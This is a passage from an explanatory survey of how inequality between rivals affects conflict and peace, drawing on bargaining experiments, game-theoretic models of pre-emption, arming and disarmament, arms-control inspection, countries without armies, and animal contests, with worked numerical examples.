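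Kimbrough and colleagues point out that where theory predicts 100% or 0%, any mistake moves the result towards the middle. The strong player also had only 14 at stake in either case, while the weak player could lose 46 or 34 by fighting. At four to one, strong players refused the coin flip more often as the session went on, so some of the unexpected peace might have disappeared with more practice.

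### Bargaining over a division

If the sides can divide the prize, they can adjust their shares to their strength, so inequality need not lead to more fighting. The political scientist Donald Wittman made this argument in 1979, reasoning that when one side becomes more likely to win, it asks for more in a settlement and its rival accepts less.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested whether 288 students in Munich would divide a prize instead of fighting over it. Pairs competed for 549 points. The two players' unit costs in a fight were 4 and 5 in the nearly equal pairs, and 2 and 7 in the unequal ones. In half the sessions, the computer first proposed a division in proportion to the players' predicted chances of winning. Nearly equal pairs were offered a split of 305 to 244, and unequal pairs 427 to 122. In the other half, both players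 named the share they wanted, and they fought if the two demands added up to more than the prize.

| | Costs of 4 and 5 | Costs of 2 and 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fights after a proposed division | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Fights after players made their own demands | 26.9% | 53.2% |
| Strong players who rejected the proposal | 9.1% | 8.6% |
| Weak players who rejected the proposal | 29.7% | 32.9% |

With a proposed division, inequality had no significant effect on how often players fought, which supports Wittman. When players had to find a division themselves, fights were about twice as common between unequal players. Half each was an obvious division for nearly equal players, and 46% of these pairs settled on it. Unequal players had no such obvious division, and fewer than 1% of pairs split the prize equally. Showing them the proportional division as a suggestion barely helped, since 51.2% still fought.

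Players also often reject a split that doesn't match their relative strength. When Herbst and colleagues offered nearly equal players a 427-to-122 split, 61.8% of the weak players rejected it. When they offered very unequal players a 305-to-244 split, 45.4% of the strong players rejected it.

When unequal players agreed on their own demands, the strong player received 311.9 on average, slightly less than the 318.5 that strong players earned by fighting. The weak player received 178.4, compared with 2.7 from fighting. All the benefit of agreeing went to the weak side, so the strong side had little reason to prefer it to fighting.

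### Why weak players refuse good offers

A weak player with a cost of 7 gave up 122 points for a fight worth 27 in theory. Weak players hardly ever made such a choice in the coin-toss experiment, where the coin gave them an even chance of coming out ahead. The proposed division guaranteed that they would end up behind, and Herbst and colleagues suggest that some people will give up points for a chance to overtake their rival. Weak players did this less often as they gained experience, rejecting only about 20% of proposals by the later rounds.

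*Evolutionary determinants of war* (2015) shows how such a preference could arise. In a small population, a strategy can spread because it harms rivals more than it harms those who use it. Players then care about the gap between their payoffs as well as the amount they receive themselves. If a player would win a fight with probability b and there are n players in the population, the smallest share it accepts is

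b × (1 + (n − 2) × b) / (n − 1).

In a very large population, this is b², the same as for players who care only about their own payoff. In the running example, the strong side accepts anything above 56.25% of the islands and the weak side anything above 6.25%. With ten players, the minimums rise to 58.3% and 8.3%. With two players, they are 75% and 25%, so only one division is acceptable to both.

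This could explain why strong players refused a coin toss that would have earned them more than fighting. When one of two players is one and a half times as strong as the other, the stronger insists on 60%. But this doesn't fully explain the refusals in Munich, because even these players would find a proportional division just acceptable. To refuse it, they would also have to want some chance of finishing first.

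Both experiments matched individuals, but the claimants to islands are countries. Ke, Morath and Seelos (2023), in *Do groups fight more?*, gave subjects a choice between a contest and a safe alternative while keeping the expected gain from fighting constant. Subjects were more inclined to fight as members of a group than alone. Groups may therefore find it harder to reach settlements that individuals accept.

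### When nobody enforces the deal

When two equal players toss a coin for a prize of 100 and the loser can still fight, the loser gets nothing by accepting the result and expects 25 from the contest. Theory therefore predicts that the loser will always fight, but in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), many losers accepted the result.

The 198 subjects kept the same partner for 30 rounds. When every pair saw a toss, 58% of losers accepted it and pairs avoided 54% of contests. When both players first had to choose the toss and pay 5 each for it, only 26% of pairs did so, but 78% of the losers accepted the result. The fee seems to have discouraged people who didn't mean to keep to the outcome. Overall, though, pairs avoided only 20% of contests. Having a fixed partner probably helped too, since someone who gives way in one round can hope their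 partner will do the same in the next. Two countries disputing a single group of islands may have no later dispute in which the winner could give way in return.

Payments worked less well without enforcement. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, let one of two equal players offer the other money to stay out of a contest for a prize of 60. When acceptance was binding, 68% of pairs avoided the contest. The rest did not, even though the average offer was 26.2 and 15 should have been enough in theory. When the receiver could take the money and still fight, only 14% avoided it. Players still did better with unenforced offers than with no offers, mainly because those who fought spent less.

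A failed offer may also provoke the person who made it. In *Why Can't We Be Friends?*, subjects who had earned the right to make an unenforced offer were more generous than those given it at random, and their pairs avoided conflict 44% more often. But when their offers failed to prevent a fight, they spent more on fighting, which cancelled the benefit.

These results provide little evidence about Beviá and Corchón's gifts, which keep the peace by giving the receiver more to lose, because the receiver in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment kept the payment whether or not it won the contest. *Peace in an unequal world* (Baier and Rittmannsberger, 2025) registered a more direct test based on Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model. Two players with unequal resources play a guns-and-butter game, and in one version they can transfer resources before it starts.

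## Whether inequality makes armed peace safer

Two armed sides can stay at peace without paying each other or drawing lots, as long as neither wants to attack. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which balance of arms makes this most likely. Powell (1996), in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, sets out the two positions. The balance-of-power school, which includes Quincy Wright and John Mearsheimer, thinks peace is safest between equals, because neither can impose its will on the other. The preponderance school, which includes A. F. K. Organski and Geoffrey Blainey, thinks it is safest when one side is clearly superior, because the stronger side then gets what it wants without fighting and the weaker side would be foolish to fight.

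Powell finds that the net effect of a shift in power is unclear because the weaker side will accept less but the stronger side asks for more. Wittman makes the same argument about settlements. The effect also depends on why a side would attack.

### Two reasons to attack

In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) distinguish two motives for attacking. The predatory motive is what a side gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful. The pre-emptive motive is what it gains by attacking instead of waiting when its rival is about to attack.

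Suppose the two claimants already have their arms and share the islands equally. Lasting peace is worth 60 to each side, with 50 coming from the islands and 10 from trade. Both sides decide at the same moment whether to attack. War does 50 of damage to each side, and the winner takes all the islands, worth 100. The odds of winning follow the ratio of the two sides' arms, but a side that strikes first triples the effect of its own arms and cuts the effect of its victim's arms to a third. Chassang and Padro i Miquel let damage depend on the enemy's arms, but here it stays constant to keep the numbers simple.

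| | Either of two equal sides | Strong side (9 times the arms) | Weak side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It attacks a peaceful rival | 40 | 48.8 | 0 |
| Both attack | 0 | 40 | −40 |
| It stays peaceful and its rival attacks | −40 | 0 | −48.8 |
| Loss from attacking a peaceful rival | 20 | 11.2 | 60 |
| Gain from attacking an aggressive rival | 40 | 40 | 8.8 |

With full information, inequality makes peace harder to keep. Peace is an equilibrium if neither side gains by attacking a peaceful rival. The pre-emptive motive doesn't matter, because each side knows that the other won't attack. Both pairs in the table can keep the peace, but the unequal pair does so by a smaller margin. If lasting peace were worth only 45, two equal sides could still keep it, but the strong side of the unequal pair would attack.

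### What a small doubt does

The result can reverse if the sides are slightly unsure of each other. When the sides are equal, each keeps the peace only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below one in three. Above that, breaking the peace is better on average, because a side saves 40 by not being caught unprepared if the other attacks, and loses 20 if the peace would have held.

Now suppose each side has its own very accurate, but not perfect, estimate of what peace is worth. For two equal sides, the reasoning goes like this:

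1. A side that estimates the value of peace at less than 40 attacks whatever it expects its rival to do, because even a peaceful rival is worth attacking.
2. A side with an estimate just above 40 knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. It therefore sees roughly an even chance of being attacked. Peace is worth hardly more to it than a surprise attack, so it attacks too.
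3. A side with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, and it faces the same problem. The reasoning spreads to higher and higher estimates.
4. It stops at 80. There, a side would lose 40 by attacking a peaceful rival and 40 by waiting for an aggressive one, so it can just tolerate an even chance of attack.

Both sides therefore attack when peace is really worth 60, even though both prefer peace and have estimates close to 60. With full information the chain never starts, because everyone knows nobody's estimate is below 40.

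The strong side keeps the peace if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 22%, and the weak side does so if it thinks the chance is below 87%. The weak side tolerates a higher risk because it would do almost as badly in a war that both sides started as in one that began with a surprise attack on it.

Each side has a lowest estimate at which it still keeps the peace. If the strong side's is higher than the weak side's, then a strong side at its limit thinks the weak side will probably stay peaceful, while a weak side at its limit thinks the strong side will probably attack. The chances of attack that the two sides see at their limits always add up to 100%, so peace survives if the chances they can tolerate add up to more than that. The total is only 67% for the equal pair and 109% for the unequal pair.

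In Chassang and Padro i Miquel's version of the same condition, the product of the two sides' losses from attacking a peaceful rival must exceed the product of their gains from attacking an aggressive one. The equal pair fails this condition because 20 × 20 is less than 40 × 40, while the unequal pair meets it because 11.2 × 60 is more than 40 × 8.8.

| Strong side's arms as a multiple of the weak side's | Least that peace must be worth, full information | Least that peace must be worth, small doubts |
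|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 80 |
| 3 | 46.4 | 70.2 |
| 9 | 48.8 | 55.1 |
| 30 | 49.6 | 50.4 |

Peace is always harder to keep with doubts than without them. When peace is worth 60, it survives small doubts only if one side has about six times the other's arms. A modest lead of three to one raises the strong side's pre-emptive motive to 50, from 40 between equals, because that side has more to lose from a surprise attack. Peace still becomes easier to keep, because the weak side's motive falls by more, from 40 to 21.4.

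The result holds only if striking first gives a large advantage. In this example, a surprise attack multiplies the attacker's strength relative to its victim by nine. If it only doubled that relative strength, equal sides could keep any peace worth more than 33.3, while very unequal sides would need one worth nearly 50. Inequality would then make peace harder to keep, even with doubts.

The weak side must also remain dangerous. If it could inflict damage of only 30, the strong side would get 68.8 from a surprise attack and would no longer want peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel therefore recommend restrained superiority rather than a monopoly of force.

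They also find that, with full information, peace always becomes safer when both sides add arms, because war becomes worse for everyone. With doubts, however, adding weapons that hurt the victim of a surprise attack much more than the attacker can make peace less safe. They suggest this may be true of guns in African civil wars but not of nuclear weapons, which can do so much damage that it hardly matters who strikes first.

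### When both sides choose their arms

Chassang and Padro i Miquel take each side's arms as given. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) let two countries choose them. In each period, the countries choose their arms at the same time, see each other's choices and then decide whether to attack, and the game ends if there is a war.

Suppose each country has 100 units of resources per period and values each period half as much as the one before. War uses up 30 units of each side's resources, the winner gains half of the loser's future resources, and the loser keeps nothing. The odds of winning follow the ratio form with m = 1.

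If neither country arms, lasting peace is worth 200 to each. But a country that bought a few weapons and attacked would get about 220, so disarmament isn't stable. If both were certain of war, each would choose 37.5 units of arms. At that level, lasting peace is worth 125 to each and war only 107.5, so neither attacks. But if both expect this peace to continue, either is tempted to save money by cutting its arms, and can go down to about 23 before the other would gain by attacking. So this level isn't stable either.

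With these numbers, the countries can stay at peace without arms if war costs more than 50. If it costs less than 12.5, they can arm and fight at once to avoid paying for arms in later periods. Between 12.5 and 50, no fixed level of arms is stable, so they choose their arms unpredictably. War is possible in every period, so peace can last a long time but not forever.

Jackson and Morelli show that the countries must then use at least some levels of each of these kinds:

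- Doves have few arms. They never attack, but others sometimes attack them.
- Hawks have many arms. They sometimes attack, but nobody attacks them.
- Deterrents have enough arms to put off some attackers, though that level wouldn't be the best choice against less heavily armed rivals.

Without deterrents, nobody would choose to be a dove. A hawk does at least as well as a dove against doves, and better against other hawks because it avoids a war. Deterrents make being a hawk less profitable, since a hawk pays for weapons it can't use against them.

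In this model, wars break out between countries with different amounts of arms, which seems to support the balance-of-power school. But the countries have equal resources and become unequal only through their own choices, so the result is weak evidence about rivals that start out unequal. It also depends on both countries arming at the same time. In Powell's earlier *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy*, states take turns, so each can respond to the other's build-up, and Jackson and Morelli note that this leads to lasting peace.

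Unequal wealth can give the richer side a reason to prefer war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, let two sides choose between fighting over their output and dividing it in proportion to their arms. War does extra damage to the loser's output. With resources of 70 and 30, all output contested and half the loser's output ruined, their formulas give these results:

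| | Rich side's arms | Poor side's arms | Rich side's payoff | Poor side's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| War | 23.4 | 19.0 | 28.8 | 15.4 |

The poor side could win mainly what the rich side produces, and war would destroy half of that, so the poor side arms less, which benefits the rich side. This happens only if the rich side can commit itself to war before either side arms, for instance by sabotaging negotiations. Once both sides have their weapons, both prefer armed peace.

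### A weaker side that grows stronger

*The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) examines what happens when a weak power with little territory gains strength. Each side can challenge the existing division of a territory by moving in troops. A lone challenger claims exactly as much as the other side will concede, so war follows only if both challenge. Neither side knows how much of a burden a challenge would be for the other, and a challenge may even bring political benefits at home.

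As the weaker power gains strength, it challenges more often, and the established power challenges less often. The table applies the paper's formulas to an established power with 70% of the land. Holding all the land is worth 1, and a smaller share is worth its square root, so each extra piece matters less to a side that already has a lot. War subtracts 0.2 from each side's payoff. If war follows, a side that challenged alone is 10 percentage points more likely to win than if both had challenged. Challenging also subtracts an amount from the challenger's payoff, equally likely to be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.6.

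| Rising power's chance of winning if both challenge | Rising power challenges | Established power challenges | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 34% | 15% |
| 50% | 61% | 31% | 19% |
| 70% | 65% | 28% | 18% |
| 80% | 71% | 15% | 11% |

At first, the rising power's greater boldness matters more, so war becomes more likely. Later, the established power increasingly gives up land without a fight. In the last row, war is least likely, but the established power is worse off.

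Baliga and Sjöström prove that a small gain in the weaker power's strength raises the risk of war if the two sides were equally likely to challenge beforehand. In that situation, the established power's larger territory matches its greater strength, but it no longer does once the weaker power grows. They treat strength as fixed while the two sides decide, so they leave out any temptation to attack a rival before it grows.

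### When strength is uncertain

*Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (Taylor, 2024) models a government that offers rebels a share of the country's resources. The rebels' strength may then change, for example because allies send help or fighters fail to turn up. Both sides see the rebels' new strength, and either can reject the division and fight. Arms are otherwise fixed.

Suppose the resources are worth 100 and war would leave 70. The two sides start equal, but the rebels may end up with three times their expected strength or a third of it. At either extreme, the stronger side would win 75% of the time and expect 52.5 from war. To rule out war in advance, the government would have to reserve 52.5 for each side, a total of 105, when only 100 is available.

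If the government starts nine times as strong, it can expect at most 67.5 from war and the rebels at most 17.5. These add up to 85, so some divisions are safe whatever happens. Under Taylor's formulas, a safe division exists only if the rebels' strength can change by no more than a factor of 2.5 when the sides start equal, or about 7.2 when the government starts nine times as strong.

Taylor concludes that unequal arms can deter war, and that peace agreements are more likely to fail between evenly matched groups. Inequality helps because even after a lucky change, the weak side is still too weak to expect much from fighting. Unlike the explanation in Chassang and Padro i Miquel's model, this one doesn't involve fear of a surprise attack.

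The government may not choose a safe division even when one exists. As uncertainty grows, it at first offers the rebels more to guarantee peace. Beyond a certain point, guaranteeing peace would mean giving up too much, so the government offers less and risks war.

### The record of wars between states

Statistical studies don't settle the dispute. Powell lists these results, mostly from data on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries:

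| Study | Safer condition |
|---|---|
| Siverson and Tennefoss | Equality |
| Kim; Moul | Preponderance |
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | Equality in the nineteenth century, preponderance in the twentieth |
| Maoz; Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman | No significant difference |
| Mansfield | Both equality and preponderance are safer than a moderate gap |

*Dangerous Dyads* (Bremer 1992) compared all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965 and found that war was more likely when neither side had overwhelming superiority, even after allowing for other differences. This condition ranked only fifth in importance among the six Bremer identified. Sharing a border ranked first and having no alliance second. The finding favours the preponderance school, but it concerns overwhelming superiority, not a moderate lead.

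Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) found that unequal pairs of countries seem less prone to conflict, but that larger and more powerful countries get into more conflicts. When only one country gains power, the second effect is larger, so the risk of conflict rises even if the stronger country is extending its lead.

Moul (2003), in *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, objects that such research often addresses the wrong question, because comparing two states' capabilities overlooks geography, alliances and a state's political ability to use what it has. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025) finds that there is still no consensus about whether equality or preponderance is more likely to cause armed disputes.

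Powell's model suggests why studies that measure only power might disagree. Two states bargain over territory, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. The risk of war is zero when each state's share of the territory is close to what it could expect from fighting, and it generally grows as the gap between them widens. An equal division is therefore safe when the states are equally strong but dangerous when one is much stronger.

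In *A Theory of Power Wars*, Herrera, Morelli and Nunnari (2020) looked for this kind of mismatch in data on 325 pairs of neighbouring states from 1960 to 2011. They measured military power by each state's share of the pair's troops, and political power by its share of the pair's GDP. A state with 60% of the troops and 40% of the GDP has a mismatch of 0.2.

Across 10,585 observations, the odds that a conflict would begin were 8.9 times as high at a mismatch of 1 as at a mismatch of 0. At a more ordinary mismatch of 0.2, the odds were about 55% higher than at 0. Three different sets of control variables gave odds ratios between 8.0 and 12.0.

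Herrera and colleagues present this as a correlation, not proof of a cause. A state that expects a conflict may recruit more troops, which would produce the same pattern. GDP is also a rough measure of what a state gets in peacetime, since a poor country can hold valuable disputed land. The data cover militarised disputes, many of which never become wars.

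## Disarming when promises do not bind

Two sides in an armed peace might both gain by cutting their forces. But a side that disarms can expect less from a war, and its rival may then want a larger share of what is in dispute.

In the earlier example of armed peace, the claimants had patrols of 18.75 and 6.25 and divided the islands 75 to 25. A war would have destroyed a fifth of the prize. Suppose the weak side scraps 5 of its 6.25 units to save on upkeep. The strong side would then win a war about 94% of the time and could expect 75 from it, up from 60. If the strong side threatens war and the two again divide the islands in proportion to their patrols, the weak side gets 6.25 instead of 25.

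The strong side could promise to leave the division alone, but it would gain by breaking that promise once the weak side had disarmed. The weak side can foresee this, so it keeps its patrols. In a commitment problem like this one, both sides would gain from an agreement, but one of them would later gain by breaking it.

A commitment problem can also cause war when power is shifting. Suppose the islands are worth 100 this year and 100 next year, and the winner of a war now keeps what the fighting leaves of them for both years. A declining side that would win 75% of the time can expect 120 from fighting now. Next year its chance of winning will fall to 10%, and a proportional division would give it only 10. Even if its rival handed over all the islands this year, it would get only 110 in total, so it fights. A promise of 20 next year would be enough to prevent the war, but by then the declining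 side would be too weak to enforce it. If its chance fell only to 25%, it could get up to 125 without fighting, and peace would be possible.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit this kind of explanation to James Fearon, Robert Powell and their own earlier work. It doesn't require either side to be irrational or badly informed.

### Whether caring about the future keeps the peace

Garfinkel and Skaperdas use a two-period example to show that patience can lead to war. Suppose two equal sides compete for a prize of 100 this year and another next year, with m = 1. Each year they buy arms and then either fight or settle. A war this year destroys 15% of each prize, but it eliminates the loser, so the winner needs no arms next year.

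If they settle this year, each gets 50 now. Next year they settle again, but each first buys 21.25 units of arms to strengthen its bargaining position, which leaves it with 28.75. If they fight this year, each has an even chance of getting 85 in both years. The table leaves out this year's arms, which both sides have already bought.

| Value of a unit next year, compared with one now | Payoff from fighting now | Payoff from settling now |
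|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 63.8 | 64.4 |
| 1 | 85 | 78.8 |

Two sides settle if they care only about this year but fight if they care equally about both years. The winner of a war doesn't have to pay to arm again, and this saving matters more to a side that cares more about next year. If both sides could make a binding promise not to arm next year, neither would fight, and each would get 100 from settling when both years count equally.

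In the theory of repeated games, by contrast, patience helps keep the peace. In work that Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace to Robert Axelrod, sides that meet repeatedly can avoid fighting because each fears what the other will do later if it cheats. Suppose the two claimants, with unit costs of 1 and 3, face the same contest every year and agree to stay unarmed and divide the islands 75 to 25. A cheat takes everything for one year, and after that both return to the simultaneous game for good. The strong side then keeps the agreement if it values next year at least 57% as much as this year. The weak side has to value next year at least 80% as much, because it has more to gain by cheating.

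The two arguments differ on whether a side can remove its rival for good. A country that might conquer its neighbour is closer to the two-period example, while a claimant that can only chase away this year's boats is closer to the repeated game. Even in long relationships, patience doesn't always reduce arming. Garfinkel and Skaperdas cite two models in which it can lead both sides to arm more.

### Why weak states refuse strong ones

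Suppose each side holds islands worth 50, but the strong side could expect 60 from a war and the weak side 20. The strong side demands islands worth 15. If it would never ask for more, the weak side should give way and keep 35. But if those islands include the weak side's main harbour, a later war might bring the strong side 70 and the weak side only 10. The strong side could then keep making demands until the weak side had 10 left, so the weak side does better to fight now, when it can expect 20.

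Giving way may also damage a state's reputation by suggesting that it will yield again. Sechser (2010), in *Goliath's Curse*, uses this to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. A challenger that understood this damage could ask for less or offer something in return, and even a target worried about its reputation would then accept. Sechser argues that strong challengers tend to underestimate the damage and offer too little. One of his cases is the 1939 crisis, in which Finland rejected Soviet territorial demands and the Soviet Union invaded.

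According to Haun's introduction to *Coercion, Survival, and War*, weak states have resisted in half the cases since the Second World War in which the United States tried to coerce them. In half of the cases where coercion failed, the dispute ended only in war.

It is harder to show that reputation is the reason. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, Sechser (2011) assembled 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. He lists several other reasons why such threats might fail:

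- The challenger has to start the fighting, so the target may not believe the threat.
- Giving in to a public demand is humiliating.
- People resist losing what they already have.

Some challengers also want the target to refuse, so that they have an excuse for war. The dataset includes such threats because a target often can't recognise them at the time. Haun considers another possibility, that strong states demand so much that giving way would endanger the target's survival. Counting refusals can't distinguish between these motives.

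Resistance may also be a poor way to deter later demands, because a small state that loses much of its army defending one island has fewer troops left to defend the next.

### Disarming in turns

If promises don't bind, two sides might still disarm by destroying weapons. In *Disarmament Games*, Deng and Conitzer (2017) let two players take turns publicly and permanently giving up options. When one player declines to give up more, they play the game with their remaining options.

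A follow-up paper, *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018), applies this to weapons. In one example, each side has two weapons, such as gunboats and mines. Using gunboats adds 1 to the user's payoff and subtracts 2 from the other side's. Using mines also subtracts 2 from the other side's payoff but adds nothing to the user's. Without disarmament, both sides use their gunboats and each ends up with −1.

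Neither side would disarm alone. If side 1 scrapped its gunboats and side 2 carried on as before, side 1 would get −2. But the two sides can disarm in this order:

1. Side 1 scraps its gunboats and keeps its mines.
2. Side 2 scraps both weapons.
3. Side 1 scraps its mines.

Both then get 0. If side 2 refused to disarm at its turn and used its gunboats, side 1 would lay its mines and side 2 would get −1, so side 2 does better to disarm. The mines are useful only as a threat, so side 1 keeps them until side 2 has no weapons left. The threat is believable because laying the mines doesn't lower side 1's payoff. If it did, even slightly, side 1 wouldn't carry out the threat.

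Without mines, neither side would scrap all its gunboats first, because the other would then keep its own. But they can take turns, each scrapping half of the gunboats it has left.

| | Side 1's remaining gunboats | Side 2's remaining gunboats | Side 1's payoff if they stop | Side 2's payoff if they stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% | −1 | −1 |
| Side 1 cuts | 50% | 100% | −1.5 | 0 |
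| Side 2 cuts | 50% | 50% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Side 1 cuts | 25% | 50% | −0.75 | 0 |
| Side 2 cuts | 25% | 25% | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Side 1 takes a risk with each cut, but side 2 gains nothing by stopping, because it would get 0, and both sides' payoffs also approach 0 if they continue. Cuts of more than half would fail. If side 1 began by scrapping three-quarters of its gunboats, side 2 could stop there and get 0.5. If the cuts were slightly less than half, side 2 would do better by continuing than by stopping.

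If both sides know which cut will be the last, the side due to make it would rather keep its weapons. The other side can foresee this, so it has no reason to make the cut before that, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier cut. Deng and Conitzer propose tossing a weighted coin in public after each step, with a small chance that the toss ends the disarmament, so that nobody knows in advance which step will be the last.

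When the sides can give up their options or weapons a fraction at a time, they can provably reach any achievable outcome that gives each side more than it could guarantee itself by keeping everything. For weapons, this holds for any number of sides, and a modest number of steps gets them close to such an outcome. When they can give up only whole options, they cannot reach some good outcomes, and determining which ones they can reach can be computationally very hard. There is also always an equilibrium in which nobody disarms.

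The condition about guarantees matters a great deal when the sides are unequal, because the weak side has to be dangerous enough for the strong side to want the weak side's weapons gone. If the weak side's gunboats reduce the strong side's payoff by only 0.5 instead of 2, the strong side gets 0.5 when both are armed. It won't give that up for the 0 it would get from complete disarmament, however small the steps are.

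The same reasoning limits how far each side can cut its patrols around the islands. With a 75-to-25 division and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, neither side gains by attacking as long as the strong side has between 2.2 and 15 times as many patrols as the weak side. The weak side could cut its patrols from 6.25 to 1.25, and the strong side could then cut its own from 18.75 to 2.75. But the strong side might stop halfway and use its temporary lead to demand a new division. The two sides could avoid this by cutting their patrols by the same percentage at the same time, which would keep the odds at three to one.

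Deng and Conitzer leave re-arming and imperfect observation to future research. Both are serious omissions, since states can build new weapons and hide old ones.

### What inspectors see

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse to limit their weapons because inspectors would learn things that help an attacker, such as where a base is vulnerable. They find that fear of secret re-arming is not enough to explain why agreements are rare, because a state could let inspectors in to prove that it was keeping its word.

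An agreement therefore needs monitoring that is good enough to deter cheating but does not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather attack than keep the agreement.

Suppose keeping an agreement leaves a state 20 better off than if its rival caught it cheating and punished it. A secret weapons programme would cost 4 and have a one-in-five chance of succeeding before the next inspection. Success would leave the state 80 better off than punishment would. If the programme hasn't succeeded by then, inspectors discover it with probability t. Compared with being punished, the state can expect

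−4 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × (1 − t) × 20 = 28 − 16t

from trying once. This is no more than 20 if t is at least one half, so inspectors need at least an even chance of catching it. If inspections that thorough would also show the rival how to win a war cheaply, no agreement is possible.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, the two sides can always reach an agreement if inspections reveal nothing of military use, however tempting it is to cheat. Some weapons are also easier to monitor than others. Warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships, so a rival can count them without anyone's help, while cyber weapons are much harder to find. An agreement that allows a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows none, because a few hidden weapons would make less difference. This is a problem for disarming in steps, since the last steps are the hardest to check.

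Coe and Vaynman examine three settings. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but it still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German re-armament. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor from outside.

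These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the problem is important, but it may not have been decisive each time. Iraq, for example, planned to resume its programmes once sanctions ended, so it had those plans to protect as well as its government. Other scholars blame domestic politics for the failure of arms control. Coe and Vaynman reply that politicians who oppose an agreement are hard to satisfy mainly because adequate inspections would be dangerous.

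Patrol ships are easy to count, which helps the small claimant. Inspections of its harbours would be riskier, because the large claimant could learn from them how to seize the harbours.

### Countries without armies

Barbey (2015), in *Non-militarisation*, counts 26 countries without an army, including 23 of the 193 members of the United Nations. Most are small, and many are islands. Nineteen never had an army, so only seven gave one up.

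Costa Rica is one of the seven. José Figueres abolished its army in 1948, after defeating government forces in a civil war. Article 12 of the 1949 constitution confirmed the decision, abolishing the army "as a permanent institution" and leaving public order to the police. Unlike a player in a disarmament game, Costa Rica has kept the right to re-arm, because the article allows military forces for national defence or under a continental agreement. Barbey, however, states that the country can't create an army even in an emergency.

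Barbey points out that Costa Rica has never used its emergency powers, although it has been invaded twice. Both invasions came from Nicaragua, the first in December 1948, before the constitution took effect, and the second in January 1955. Each time Costa Rica appealed to the Organization of American States, which intervened. In 1955 the United States also sold it four fighter planes for a token price. Costa Rica could manage without an army partly because others were willing to help. It abolished the army at least as much because of politics at home as because of its neighbours.

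A constitutional ban alone is weak evidence of disarmament. Japan's constitution says that the country will never maintain land, sea or air forces, but in 2013 Japan had the sixth-largest military budget in the world.

Seven of Barbey's 26 countries have defence or friendship treaties with other states, some of which allow foreign troops. These aren't the same seven that gave up their armies. Counting only formal treaties may understate how many countries have a protector, since Costa Rica relied on a regional organisation. The Wikipedia *List of sovereign states without armed forces* includes only 21 states and says that many have long-standing agreements with a former colonial power or another protector.

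Liechtenstein is a possible exception. It has no army in peacetime and no defence agreement with Switzerland. In both world wars, Switzerland built its defences along the Rhine, which left Liechtenstein outside them. Nobody invaded it, perhaps because there was little to gain.

Barbey concludes that these countries are safe. But a list of countries that exist today leaves out any that lost their independence because they had no army. In *A Farewell to Arms*, Williams (2016) found that researchers had hardly examined how having no army affects security.

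If these countries were practising strategic restraint, their rivals should have armed less in response. Barbey's list doesn't record what the neighbours did, and the 19 countries that never had an army made no cuts for a neighbour to respond to. The help Costa Rica received in 1955 is better documented than any restraint by Nicaragua.

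## Why smaller animal groups retreat, and when they do not

Animals compete for territory, food and mates, and the weaker side often leaves before a fight starts. Biologists also use game theory to analyse these contests. They assume that animals inherit ways of behaving, so behaviour that leads to more offspring becomes more common. The analysis doesn't require animals to work out a best reply.

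An evolutionarily stable strategy, the biologists' counterpart of a Nash equilibrium, is one that no rare alternative can invade once the whole population follows it. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) gives the exact condition. Strategy I is stable against an alternative J if I does better than J against followers of I, or if both do equally well against followers of I and I does better than J against followers of J.

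### When the weaker animal gives way

Suppose two animals of different size meet over a territory. Each can escalate (fight until one side wins) or display (threaten, but leave if the other escalates). Biologists call this the Hawk-Dove game. Winning the territory raises an animal's expected number of offspring by 1, and an injury lowers it by 2. If both escalate, the larger animal wins 75% of the time and the loser gets injured. If both display, each has an even chance of getting the territory.

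| | Smaller animal escalates | Smaller animal displays |
|---|---|---|
| Larger animal escalates | Larger 0.25, smaller −1.25 | Larger 1, smaller 0 |
| Larger animal displays | Larger 0, smaller 1 | Larger 0.5, smaller 0.5 |

The larger animal does better by escalating, whatever the smaller one does. If the larger animal escalates, the smaller one gets 0 by leaving and −1.25 by fighting, so it leaves.

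A strategy has to cover both roles, because the same animal may be larger than one opponent and smaller than the next. If each role is equally common, animals that escalate when larger and leave when smaller average 0.5 per meeting. In a population of such animals, neither one that always escalated nor one that always displayed could spread, because they would average only −0.125 and 0.25, respectively.

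Maynard Smith and Parker show that the smaller animal gives way if the cost of injury, relative to the value of winning, is more than

(its own chance of winning) / (its rival's chance of winning).

Here that is one third. If an injury meant only 0.2 fewer offspring, the smaller animal could expect to gain 0.1 offspring by fighting and would not retreat.

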